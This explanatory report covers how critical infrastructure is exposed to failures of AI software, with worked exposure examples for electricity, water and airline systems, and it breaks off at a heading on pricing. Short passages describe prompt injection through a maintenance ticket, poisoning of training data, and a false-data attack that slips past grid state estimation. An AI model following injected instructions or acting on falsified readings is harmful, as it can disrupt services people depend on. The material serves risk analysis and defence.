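# Exposure of critical infrastructure to failures of AI software

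## What it means for infrastructure to be exposed to AI failure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose interruption would seriously harm a society's safety, health or economy. It includes electricity and water supply, air transport, communications, and the public agencies that pay benefits and collect taxes. Operators of these systems have automated parts of their work for decades. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), software that works out how to produce its outputs from data or encoded knowledge instead of only following steps that a person wrote down. AI forecasts demand for power, schedules maintenance, scores claims for signs of fraud, and writes some of the software these systems run on. Exposure to AI failure is the extent to which a fault in AI software can interrupt or degrade the service a system provides.

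Congress wrote the main US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and it remains law. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety, so software can qualify as well as a dam. Under the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, infrastructure is critical if an essential service needs it. Listing vital assets one by one proved hard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the US national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos. US policy has since shifted partly towards keeping functions running, with the aim of making any single component less critical. Focusing on functions suits AI better because an inventory of dams and substations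 is unlikely to include a demand-forecasting model, even though a utility can come to rely on one so heavily that it struggles to plan a day without it.

### Advice and control

Office and business computing handles billing, email and records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve when the level in a tank falls below a set point. A fault in OT can flood a basement or burn out a motor, rather than just produce a wrong bill as a fault in billing software would.

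Engineers often picture an industrial site as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, the screens operators use to supervise a process, the systems that oversee the whole site, and the business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, places predictive models mainly in the plant levels and language models mainly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024), by Crichton, Ji and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on US government reports and research literature. It found no explicit example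 of generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) in operational technology (OT), although operators were considering it for tasks such as real-time control of energy infrastructure with people in the loop. Neither document is recent enough to establish where language models are used now.

How a model's output is used matters more than the model's level in the stack. In an advisory system, a person can accept or reject the output before it takes effect. In closed-loop control, the output acts on the system without a person approving each action. A model that recommends a pump schedule to a shift engineer is advisory, but it becomes closed-loop if it is connected directly to the pumps. The terms come from engineering but also apply to office work. For example, software that stops a benefit payment without a caseworker's approval exercises closed-loop control over a payment system.

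CISA makes nearly the same distinction, between passive and active AI. It suggests that operators run a passive system's recommendations through their existing change-approval process, and it urges caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". An approval step mostly gives operators time and a chance to notice a problem. But an advisory system is effectively a closed loop if an engineer accepts every recommendation within two seconds.

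### The kinds of AI, and what does not count

Forecasting models estimate a future quantity, such as tomorrow evening's electricity demand. Risk-scoring models estimate how likely something is in a particular case, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent or that a transformer will fail within a month. Both usually come from supervised learning, in which a program learns a pattern from past cases with known answers and can then apply it to new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled.

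An optimiser chooses among actions, such as which pumps to run to maintain pressure at the lowest cost. Some optimisers learn, often by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its strategy. Its behaviour then depends on what the reward measures, so if the engineers reward low energy use and leave out wear on the valves, the program may save energy by wearing out the valves.

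Large language models generate text or code in response to a request in ordinary language. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and the models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, code and websites. A reader may catch a chatbot's mistake, but an agent may already have changed a database by the time anyone reads about its mistake.

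Every model that learns from data is vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which it is used and those in its training data. A demand model trained on ten mild summers has little relevant data for predicting demand in a record heatwave. A model of a treatment plant loses accuracy when the plant changes its process. CISA calls this gradual loss model drift and lists it among the main risks of AI in OT. Unusual conditions are also often the ones in which the service has the least room for error.

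Much of the automation in infrastructure is not AI in this sense. Ladder logic, a way of programming industrial controllers that imitates diagrams of electrical relays, follows rules an engineer wrote, such as starting a pump when the tank is low. The European Commission excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people from its definition of AI. The National Law Review's summary of the Commission's guidelines also lists spreadsheets, databases and forecasts from simple historical averages as outside the definition.

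People disagree about where this boundary lies. CISA counts ladder logic as a kind of AI that does not learn, while the Commission excludes some uses of logistic regression, a long-established statistical formula that turns facts about a case into a probability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the EU's AI Act does cover logistic regression when an authority uses it to assess eligibility for public benefits. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The line between written rules and learned behaviour is the useful one for studying failure, because an engineer can read a rule and check it against what the plant needs, which is much harder with a learned model.

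A good deal of the evidence about AI failures still comes from rule-based systems. The consequences of a failure depend on where the component sat, who was watching it and what they could do without it, and much less on whether its output came from a rule or a neural network. An airline that loses its crew-scheduling software has crews in the wrong cities with either kind of system. Rule-based systems are therefore a fairly good guide to what happens after a learned model fails, though a poor guide to how often such models fail.

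### Exposure as a product of three factors

How exposed a service is to a component depends on how much the service relies on it, how often it fails, and how badly the service copes without it. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure:

exposure = dependence × failure rate × harm per failure

The expected harm per year from an AI component is its failure rate multiplied by dependence and by harm per failure. The failure rate is the number of times the component fails in a year. Dependence is the share of those failures that reach the service. Harm per failure is the loss from a failure that reaches the service, once staff have switched to their fallback, a simpler automatic or manual procedure for when the normal system is unavailable.

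This is the ordinary definition of risk, probability times consequence, with dependence as a separate factor. Dependence is separate because it is the factor that changes when an operator uses the same model differently. Under the European Union's directive, governments consider similar factors when they decide which operators are critical: how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and how long a disruption could be, and what alternatives exist. Harm per failure varies enormously between sectors. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts an error at a bank, which may cause a needless fraud alert, with one at a water utility, which may leave pipes dry.

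Grid operators use day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand to schedule reserves (spare generating capacity) and so avoid the strain that can lead to rolling blackouts, as *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains. Suppose a tool that makes these forecasts badly underestimates demand on ten days a year, a hypothetical figure.

At first the utility treats the tool's forecasts as advice. Engineers compare each one with the weather and last week's demand, and they correct eight of the ten bad forecasts. The other two get through, but the engineers are still watching and see by midday that demand is running high, so the utility has to buy only 500 megawatt-hours of emergency power each time. Later the utility connects the tool directly to the software that decides which power stations will run. All ten bad forecasts now take effect, and nobody checks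 until evening, when it is too late to start the slower and cheaper plants, so the utility has to buy 1,500 megawatt-hours of emergency power each time.

| How the utility uses the tool | Share of failures that get through | Failures a year | Emergency power per failure (MWh) | Emergency power a year (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.2 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Closed loop | 1.0 | 10 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
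| Closed loop, model with half the failures | 1.0 | 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Closed loop, automatic check that stops seven in ten | 0.3 | 10 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Exposure rises fifteenfold between the top two rows, although the model is the same. The vendor's accuracy tests would show no change, because they measure only the failure rate. Halving the model's failures would halve the exposure, but the automatic check reduces it by more in this example. The check compares each forecast with a crude estimate, such as last week's demand adjusted for the weather, and uses the crude estimate to set the schedule when the two differ too much. CISA recommends similar thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

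The utility may still have been right to let the tool act without engineers correcting it. Engineers sometimes override good forecasts, and the tool may cause less trouble overall than they did. Exposure includes only the harm that comes through the component, not the harm it prevents.

The formula also treats its three factors as independent, which they are not. Staff have little reason to keep checking a tool that rarely fails, so they come to depend on it more. They also get less practice at the manual procedure, so each failure does more harm. CISA warns of both effects. A more reliable model may therefore lower exposure by less than calculated, and could in principle raise it.

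Averages also hide the size of single events. A grid may absorb ten shortfalls of 300 megawatts but collapse under one of 3,000. Analysts also cannot simply add up the results for separate utilities, because ten utilities that use the same model may all underestimate demand on the same hot evening, when none has power to sell to the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that were meant to be independent. In a cascading failure, each failure raises the chance or size of the next, as when one overloaded line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines. An operator can defend a particular use of AI with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A convincing safety case has to address these possibilities as well as the average.

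### Four routes from AI to disruption

The most familiar route is a wrong output, in which the model runs as its developers intended but gives a bad answer, such as a forecast that is too low or an invented maintenance instruction. False alarms are also wrong outputs, and they can shut down equipment unnecessarily and distract operators from real faults. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Testing reduces the risk of wrong outputs but can't eliminate it because, as Crichton and colleagues point out, nobody can test every input a generative system might receive. They also describe a clash of cultures, in which infrastructure rules tend to require that a system will or will not do something, while a model's output comes only with a probability.

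An unavailable AI service can do as much damage as a mistaken one. An excellent model may be unreachable because the supplier's data centre has failed or a network link is down. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A correct answer is also useless if it arrives a minute late to a controller that needs it within a fraction of a second. Accuracy tests do not measure either problem. The outcome depends on the fallback, and manual operation is not a workable one if staff have lost the skill to run the plant by hand.

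Software changes can expose a system to AI failure even if the system contains no AI. A language model may write a change to a billing program or a controller. AI may also prompt a change that people write, for example by reporting a security flaw that engineers then patch in a hurry, breaking something else. In both cases the service may fail long after the AI was used, because the change may carry a latent defect, a fault that stays harmless until particular conditions expose it, such as the first leap day or the first storm. Operators usually protect against faulty changes with a staged rollout, in which they release the change to a small part of the system and extend it only if nothing breaks. Responsibility for a failure is hardest to assign when AI's influence comes through a software change. A person probably approved the change, and investigators may have no record of which lines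 a model wrote, so it is often unclear whether AI caused an outage or only contributed to it.

The remaining route is to manipulate the AI's inputs. An attacker can falsify sensor readings, or corrupt the data from which a model learns, so that the model itself makes the damaging decision. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a maintenance ticket, and the model follows them. If the AI already has access to the control system, the attacker does not need to break in. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Crichton and colleagues distinguish all such failures of AI inside infrastructure from malicious use, in which an attacker uses AI to make some other part of the system fail. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting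 Cyberattacks* describes malicious use of this kind, in which attackers used AI-generated code against industrial controllers.

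## AI in electricity and water systems

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so supply has to match demand at every instant. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, describes this need for a "constant and instantaneous match" in its *Resource Performance Expectations Refresher Training 2026* (2026). If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its standard value, 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which widens the gap between supply and demand.

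Grid operators plan a day ahead how to balance supply and demand. They forecast demand, choose which power stations will run, and calculate whether the lines can carry the resulting flows. The next day, they correct the plan's errors and respond to breakdowns. In the deployments that operators and vendors described in 2025 and 2026, AI mostly forecasts and advises, while people or conventional software still control the flow of power. Nobody has a full count of how AI is used, though. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to list every use of AI because it did not know how widely they used it, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*.

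### Forecasting demand and renewable output

Electricity demand forecasts use the expected weather, the calendar and recent consumption to estimate the megawatts needed each hour. Wind and solar forecasts use the same weather to estimate supply. Small errors in the weather forecast can be expensive. Tami Wilson, chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, said that one degree can change the utility's demand by about 100 MW, and that emergency power to cover a shortage can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Utility Dive reported that Santee Cooper plans to improve its demand forecasts with Google's WeatherNext 2, a machine-learning weather model, and is building a custom version that accounts for two lakes large enough to have their own microclimate.

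The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand, has used machine learning to predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much electricity large flexible customers will consume (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. Staff consult the results on an internal website, so both tools are advisory.

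ERCOT averages the predictions of seven kinds of model, most of which are usually built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average of the group that the present case falls into. Its forecast therefore stops changing once the temperature passes the highest in its training data, even if real demand keeps climbing, which is an example of distribution shift. Averaging several such models helps little, because they all flatten out at the same point. For some extreme weather, ERCOT runs a separate neural network, which can extend a trend beyond past data but may do so incorrectly. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, also lists extreme cases absent from training among the obstacles to using AI in grid operation.

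Older forecasting methods can also fail in unusual weather. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in the Canadian province of Quebec, researched neural-network forecasts for five years before putting them into use in October 2023. According to Verdict, during a heatwave on 22 May 2024 the older of the utility's two existing models wrongly predicted that demand would fall as usual, and an operator had to intervene. The neural network anticipated the unusual pattern. This example covers only one day and was reported by the company itself, but it is a reason not to assume that the learned model is always more likely to fail.

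Hydro-Québec still runs both kinds of model side by side and sends large disagreements to a person, according to Power Technology. The comparison can catch an error that only one model makes, but it will probably miss a wrong temperature forecast that both models use, since both may then be wrong in the same way.

### Choosing which power stations run

Large thermal power stations can take many hours to start, so operators choose most of the next day's plants in advance, a process engineers call unit commitment. Each plant can be on or off in each hour, so 100 plants have 2^2,400 possible schedules over a day. Conventional optimisation software searches these for a cheap schedule that allows for every plant's start-up time and minimum running time.

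Learned methods might find power plant schedules faster. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, ran a contest on this problem using data from the Irish power system. The contest closed in March 2026. The reasoning given in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) is that grids run around the clock and their conditions recur, so they produce plenty of training data. EPRI still treated it as an open question whether AI could speed up such calculations and keep them accurate. The argument from recurring conditions is weakest for the days that worry operators most, because those days have few precedents. If a learned schedule leaves a slow-starting plant off on such a day, operators can't correct the mistake in the late afternoon because the plant would take too long to start.

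Before choosing which plants to run, a grid operator has to know which plants and lines will be available. Owners ask permission to take equipment out of service for repair, and staff check that the outages do not clash. CAISO now has AI agents in production for this work. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the vendor's account, reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission outage requests a day across much of the western United States. Every night the agents compare the next day's requests with past outages, check their effect on the market and flag anomalies in under eight minutes. Human reviewers make the final decision. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites the passages it used.

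Those results are about speed. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO chose reviewing time as its first measure of success and was still working out a baseline during the pilot. Time saved does not measure how often the agents overlook a dangerous combination, such as two repairs that are harmless separately but together leave a town dependent on a single power line. If the nightly report flags 20 of 500 requests, a reviewer will naturally spend less time on the other 480, which would include any combination the agents missed.

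### Calculating flows on the lines

Electricity divides itself among all the available paths according to physics, so an operator cannot simply route it from a plant to a city. The calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings the network can actually carry is called optimal power flow. It treats the grid as a set of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In a common simplified version, every bus *i* has to satisfy

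generation at *i* − demand at *i* = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here θ is the voltage angle, or how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind a reference. Bᵢⱼ describes how readily the line between buses i and j carries power. The right-hand side adds up the flows leaving the bus. The full version, AC optimal power flow, also calculates voltage levels. Every line, generator and voltage has limits, and excessive voltage drove the disconnections in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

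Solving the full equations for a large grid is slow. ERCOT says the time its calculation takes limits how many situations it can study in real time, and it listed machine learning as a possible remedy, not as something in use. The usual proposal is to solve thousands of cases by conventional means and use the results to train a neural network to predict generator settings directly from demand. But nothing in an ordinary neural network ensures that total generation equals demand plus line losses. If customers and line losses take 30,000 MW and the network's settings add up to 29,850 MW, the settings fall 150 MW short. Testers normally assign the difference to one designated generator, which may then exceed its own limit.

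*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen methods for choosing generator settings on standard test grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses, training them on 10,000 solved cases per grid and testing them on 1,000 others. Under ordinary conditions on the 118-bus grid, a plain neural network's settings differed from the correct ones by 0.3% on average. On a heavily loaded and congested version of that grid, the same network, without retraining, had an error of 87%. Many of the failed answers looked much cheaper than the correct ones, because a schedule that ignores the limits of the lines can use the cheapest plants.

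A popular remedy is to penalise a neural network during training whenever it breaks a physical rule. In the congested test, networks trained this way broke the limits about as badly as the plain one. Only methods that ran conventional optimisation after the neural network kept violations low, and the extra step removed much of the speed advantage. One took 564 milliseconds per answer on the 118-bus grid, against 11 for the plain network. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the learned methods, because the optimisers received the congested grid's new operating limits and the networks did not. The same mismatch would realistically arise if an operator left a model in place after the limits changed. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reached a similar result for local distribution grids, where the fastest learned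 method gave no usable solutions.

Learned methods can also depend on details that have no physical meaning. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) made 13 kinds of change to a grid's data that should not change the answer, such as renumbering the buses or recording one generator as two smaller ones. They tested two trained models that anyone can download and 15 untrained versions of common designs. Every one gave different answers under at least six of the changes, and under at least four when the researchers loosened their very strict tolerance a thousandfold.

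GridSFM-Open, one of the downloadable models, could give a utility a different dispatch if the utility updates its database and exports the same grid in a different order. The problem was traced to an indexing bug and three fragile choices in the code that prepares data for the neural network. Both dispatches may be physically possible, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that either would harm a grid. An accuracy test that always uses the original order would not reveal the defect.

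The way researchers score violations can also hide danger. *LUMINA* (2026) combines the violations across a grid into one figure and divides it by the square root of the number of buses, to make grids of different sizes comparable. On a 10,000-bus grid, this divides the contribution of a single overloaded line by 100, although one overloaded line can be enough to start a cascading failure. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) instead calculates the worst violation a neural network could produce anywhere in a range of inputs, and trains the neural network to reduce it. This worst-case figure is much closer to what an operator needs to know. However, the largest grid in that work had 793 buses, whereas EPRI is designing its planning software for models of 150,000.

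### Balancing supply and demand in real time

Dispatch software adjusts the output of power stations every few minutes, and automatic controllers make finer corrections every few seconds. Both have been closed loops for decades, but they follow equations that engineers wrote. Reinforcement learning could in principle replace some of these equations with a strategy learned by trial and error. The learning has to happen in a simulator because operators cannot allow trial and error on a live grid.

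The simulator used for training will differ from the real grid. Suppose a program has learned that a certain gas plant can add 50 MW in five minutes, but a worn valve limits the real plant to 30 MW. The program detects a shortfall and requests more power, the plant catches up late, and output overshoots. The reinforcement-learning method in Liu and colleagues' benchmark did poorly even under the same conditions as in training. Its generator settings were off by 61% on the 30-bus grid and 15% on the 118-bus grid. Liu and colleagues did not tune each method exhaustively, so another implementation might do better.

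Reserves are the main protection against all these errors. On a hypothetical grid with a peak demand of 30,000 MW, the operator schedules enough plants to meet the forecast and keeps another 1,500 MW in reserve.

| | 2% under-forecast (MW) | 7% under-forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 29,400 | 27,900 |
| Reserves | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total available | 30,900 | 29,400 |
| Actual peak | 30,000 | 30,000 |
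| Balance | 900 spare | 600 short |

The reserves absorb the 2% error, and customers notice nothing. But the remaining 900 MW of reserves would not cover the loss of a single 1,000 MW power station, so the operator will look for more.

With the 7% error, the grid uses all its reserves and is still 600 MW short. If the forecast is only advice, engineers notice the error by noon. They close the gap by starting 350 MW of fast-starting gas turbines, buying 150 MW from a neighbouring grid and paying factories to use 100 MW less. The operator also declares an energy emergency, which is a graded alert. CAISO's *2026 RC West Summer Readiness* (2026), a briefing for western grid operators, included the rules for these alerts on its agenda. With no reserves left, the operator would have to cut off customers at the next plant failure.

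If the forecast feeds the scheduling software in a closed loop, the same 2,100 MW error also affects other decisions. The software schedules for an evening with ample supply, so it commits 300 MW to a neighbouring grid and uses up batteries in the afternoon that should have supplied 200 MW at the peak. The gap grows from 600 to 1,100 MW. Nobody checks until five o'clock, when neighbouring grids have no power to sell and it is too late to give the factories the notice they need. The gas turbines still provide 350 MW, but the operator has to disconnect the remaining 750 MW of demand, about one customer in forty, and rotate the outages so that no district is without power for long. If the operator hesitates, the frequency falls until automatic relays disconnect customers instead.

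Moderate errors can add up to the same result. If the demand forecast is 3% too low, or 900 MW, and wind farms deliver 3,200 MW instead of the expected 4,000, the combined error is 1,700 MW, which is more than the reserves. A hot, still evening can produce both errors at once, so an operator who sizes reserves as if they were independent will keep too little. According to the American Public Power Association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grid, found in June 2026 that the grid had performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing its margin for error.

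### Language models in emergencies

When a power line or plant fails, operators may face a flood of alarms and have minutes to find the ones that matter. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, an alarm program that was not AI failed, leaving operators in Ohio unaware that they were losing lines. EPRI has built an advisory assistant called aLLarMa that answers questions about alarms in plain English, and the 2026 version suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the grid's data separate from the language model and says its guardrails eliminate hallucinations. The guardrails may well eliminate invented alarm readings, but errors in suggested actions are harder to rule out because they can also come from misjudging what the readings call for.

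Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help operators in real time.

Some research systems go further and act, though only on simulated grids. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that looks for overloaded lines and for voltages more than 5% from normal. It then changes generator settings or switches lines and recalculates the flows, repeating this until no violation remains or it runs out of attempts. In one example, the agent disconnected a line, found excessive voltage at two buses, lowered the generator settings and confirmed that the problem was gone. The language model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) only proposes actions, using a fixed format so that existing grid software can check them before an operator sees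 them.

Checking each proposed action against a simulation of the grid's physics can catch one that would overload a line, but only if the simulated grid matches the real one. *PFAgent* (2026) warns that general-purpose language models silently alter network specifications even when they write code for simple power-flow studies. If an agent enters a line's capacity as 500 MW when it is really 400 MW, a flow of 450 MW will pass the check. The check therefore has to use a copy of the network that the agent cannot edit. Agents can also choose the wrong calculation. In *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), an agent built to study new grid connections picked the correct tool in 42 of 50 scenarios.

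Operating procedures are harder to check than power flows. A power-flow calculation does not include the location of repair crews, so it will not flag a switching sequence that energizes a line someone is working on. A language model can produce such a sequence by inventing a step or by retrieving a procedure written before the substation was rebuilt. Citations help the operator catch these errors if there is time to open them.

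EPRI has tested language models' knowledge of the power sector with questions from 94 experts in 35 areas. EPRI (2026) reported that leading models scored about 83–86% on multiple-choice questions, but only about 46–71% on expert-level questions without answer options, which an operator in an emergency would also lack. The exact scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models in the first published round, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*. But EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which adds new models as they appear, still reports a drop in accuracy on expert-level tasks.

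Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Talkington (2025), in *VArsity*, describes a power-engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. Most students could do this with the 2023 version, but the 2025 class found a newer version's errors much harder to identify. The two classes had different students, and none of this tested licensed operators. Still, the safety of an advisory system depends on its user's ability to spot bad answers, and users may not spot the remaining errors even when there are fewer of them.

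The EPRI Journal advises utilities to start using AI where errors are easy to detect and do little harm. An emergency switching order meets neither condition. Mistakes may also be difficult to investigate. An expert in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

### Faulty and falsified measurements

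Even a sound model gives bad answers if its input is wrong, and wrong input is common. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its market prices came from erroneous data entering its dispatch software, and that some could go undetected for more than six months. It was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner. Old data can do as much damage as wrong data. At the industry panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data leads AI agents to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. For example, an agent that uses a ten-minute-old reading of the flow on a power line may recommend moving power onto that line when it has since reached capacity.

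Sensor data can also change gradually. *When AI Meets the Power Grid* (Antukh, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a maintenance model passes every review, but the pattern of its sensor data then shifts. Six months later, the model misses the alerts for a turbine that has run past its service limit. Each reading may look normal by itself, so a simple alarm on high or low values would not detect the shift.

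Grid operators have long used software called state estimation to detect bad readings. It finds the state of the grid that best fits all the measurements and flags any that do not fit. Suppose 100 MW flows into a junction and meters show 60 and 40 MW leaving it. If a fault changes the 60 to 80, the readings no longer add up and the software flags the error. If an attacker changes the 60 to 80 and also changes the incoming 100 to 120, the readings are false but still add up.

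In a simplified model of a power grid, the measurements are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the network turns that state into measurements, and e is random error. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the mismatch z − Hx̂ as small as possible. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, for any false shift c, the estimate moves to x̂ + c. The mismatch becomes z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, so the check for bad measurements gives no warning. The attack is demanding because it requires knowing the network and controlling enough meters.

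AI adds two opportunities for manipulation through falsified readings. A learned dispatcher in a closed loop would act on them at once, whereas an engineer might question a sudden doubling of demand in a quiet suburb. An attacker could also falsify readings slowly over months, so that a forecasting model trained on them keeps underestimating demand after the false readings stop. Retraining on recent data, the usual fix for distribution shift, would then reinforce the error until someone cleaned the data.

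### Water treatment and distribution

Water utility staff forecast demand, schedule pumps, calculate pipe pressures and adjust treatment as the source water changes. Machine-learning models can help them forecast demand, locate likely leaks and choose pump schedules or chemical doses.

Water systems differ from electricity grids mainly in having more storage, so forecast failures are usually less urgent. If a town uses 50 million litres a day and has 10 million litres in its tanks above the safe minimum, pumping to a forecast that is 10% too low drains the tanks by 5 million litres a day. They reach the safe minimum after two days, which gives staff plenty of time to notice the level dropping. In the electricity example above, a 7% error used up the reserves in one evening. Forecast failures in water become more urgent when a burst main or a large fire empties the tanks quickly.

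Errors in water quality are more dangerous because storage can spread them. Treatment plants add coagulants, chemicals that make fine dirt clump together so that filters can remove it, and the right dose depends on the source water. A dosing model trained in calm weather may set the wrong dose when a storm washes mud into the river. Faulty sensors also cause wrong doses. If a dirty probe shows half the actual chlorine level, a closed-loop controller will add more chlorine to correct a shortage that does not exist. The badly treated water may be in the tanks and on its way to customers before anyone notices. With an advisory system, an operator can test a sample by hand before changing the dose.

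Like its electrical counterpart, pump control software trained in a simulator can fail when the simulated network differs from the real one. For example, a utility's records may show a valve as open when a repair crew left it shut. Software trained on a simulation built from those records will run the pumps as if water could pass through the valve, and pressure may drop on the far side. Low pressure is a health risk because dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks.

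Outsiders cannot easily tell how much control utilities are handing to AI. Santee Cooper, which supplies water as well as power, plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", though Wilson said that accountability and risk management would stay with people. The utility declined to tell reporters which processes it meant.

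## AI in airline reservations, airline operations and air traffic management

If a computer fails before departure, an airline can normally hold the flight until staff fix the problem, whereas a power grid has to balance supply and demand at every instant. Failures of airline software therefore mostly cause delays and rarely cause accidents. The delays spread quickly, though, because most aircraft and crews have to fly somewhere else later the same day.

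### The systems behind one journey

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Denver to Newark. Her travel app sends a request to a search engine, which combines flight schedules with airlines' published fares. Each fare has rules, such as a minimum stay or a fee for changes. The search engine also checks the airline's seat inventory, which limits how many seats the airline will sell in each price category. A cabin with forty empty seats may therefore have none left at the lowest fare.

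When a passenger pays, the reservation system creates a booking record with their name, flights and contact details, and issues an electronic ticket linked to it. At check-in, a departure control system reads the record, assigns the passenger a seat and counts their bags. On US flights, it also needs clearance from the government's passenger-screening system before it can issue a boarding pass.

Her weight and that of her bags then enter the weight-and-balance calculation. The airline adds up the weights of the aircraft, fuel, passengers, bags and cargo, and works out where the loaded aircraft balances:

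centre of gravity = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of each item and xᵢ is its distance from a fixed point near the nose. If loaders put 1,000 kg of cargo in the rear hold of a 60,000 kg aircraft instead of the planned front hold, 15 metres further forward, the centre of gravity moves back by 25 cm. The permitted range may be only about a metre. Pilots use the total weight to choose their take-off speeds and the centre of gravity to set the tail for take-off, so wrong figures can leave the aircraft short of runway or make its nose rise too early.

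Crew software assigns pilots and cabin crew who are qualified, rested and in the right city. Air traffic managers may give the flight a later take-off time if bad weather has reduced the number of aircraft that can land at Newark.

| System that fails | Effect on a flight due to leave within the hour | Does it stop the departure? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and fares | New customers cannot buy seats | No |
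| Seat inventory | Staff cannot reliably sell or reassign seats | Rarely |
| Booking record | Staff cannot see changes or rebook people | Sometimes |
| Check-in | Staff process passengers by hand, slowly | Usually only delays it |
| Weight and balance | Pilots lack the figures they need for take-off | Yes |
| Crew assignment | Nobody can confirm a legal crew | Yes, unless the crew is already aboard |
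| Air traffic flow | Managers hold flights or space them further apart | Often |

A system outage delayed United Airlines flights on 16 November 2026. It lasted about an hour and 40 minutes from the first pilots' reports, according to ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). Pilots told air traffic controllers that the problem was in a system that helps them determine an aircraft's final weight. Ewing (2026), in *‘Widespread System Outage’ Snarls United Flights*, reported that a crew in Denver made the first radio report at 4:02 p.m. Eastern time and counted at least 30 affected flights at 12 airports. The flight-tracking site FlightAware showed about 600 delayed United flights that evening, though some may have had other causes.

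The outage affected more than weights. According to Ewing, the system for requesting pushback from the gate also failed at Chicago O'Hare, and a ramp controller at Newark said the outage affected how ground crews received gate changes. These simultaneous failures suggest a fault in something the functions shared, but United did not immediately say which system had failed. In August 2025, a similar problem with United's Unimatic system, which supplies flight information to the weight-and-balance software and other systems, delayed more than 1,000 flights. United said in 2026 that there was no sign of a cybersecurity problem, and nobody has established that AI played any part.

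A plausible wrong figure is more dangerous than an outage that stops figures from arriving, because it is harder to notice. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham, England, in July 2020 weighing about 1,200 kg more than its load sheet stated. Updated software had assigned a child's standard weight to women with the title "Miss". The error did not endanger the flight, and the software was not AI, but an AI model that estimated passenger or baggage weights could make a similar mistake. Pilots would have little reason to question a load sheet that was wrong by 2%.

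### Pricing and overbooking

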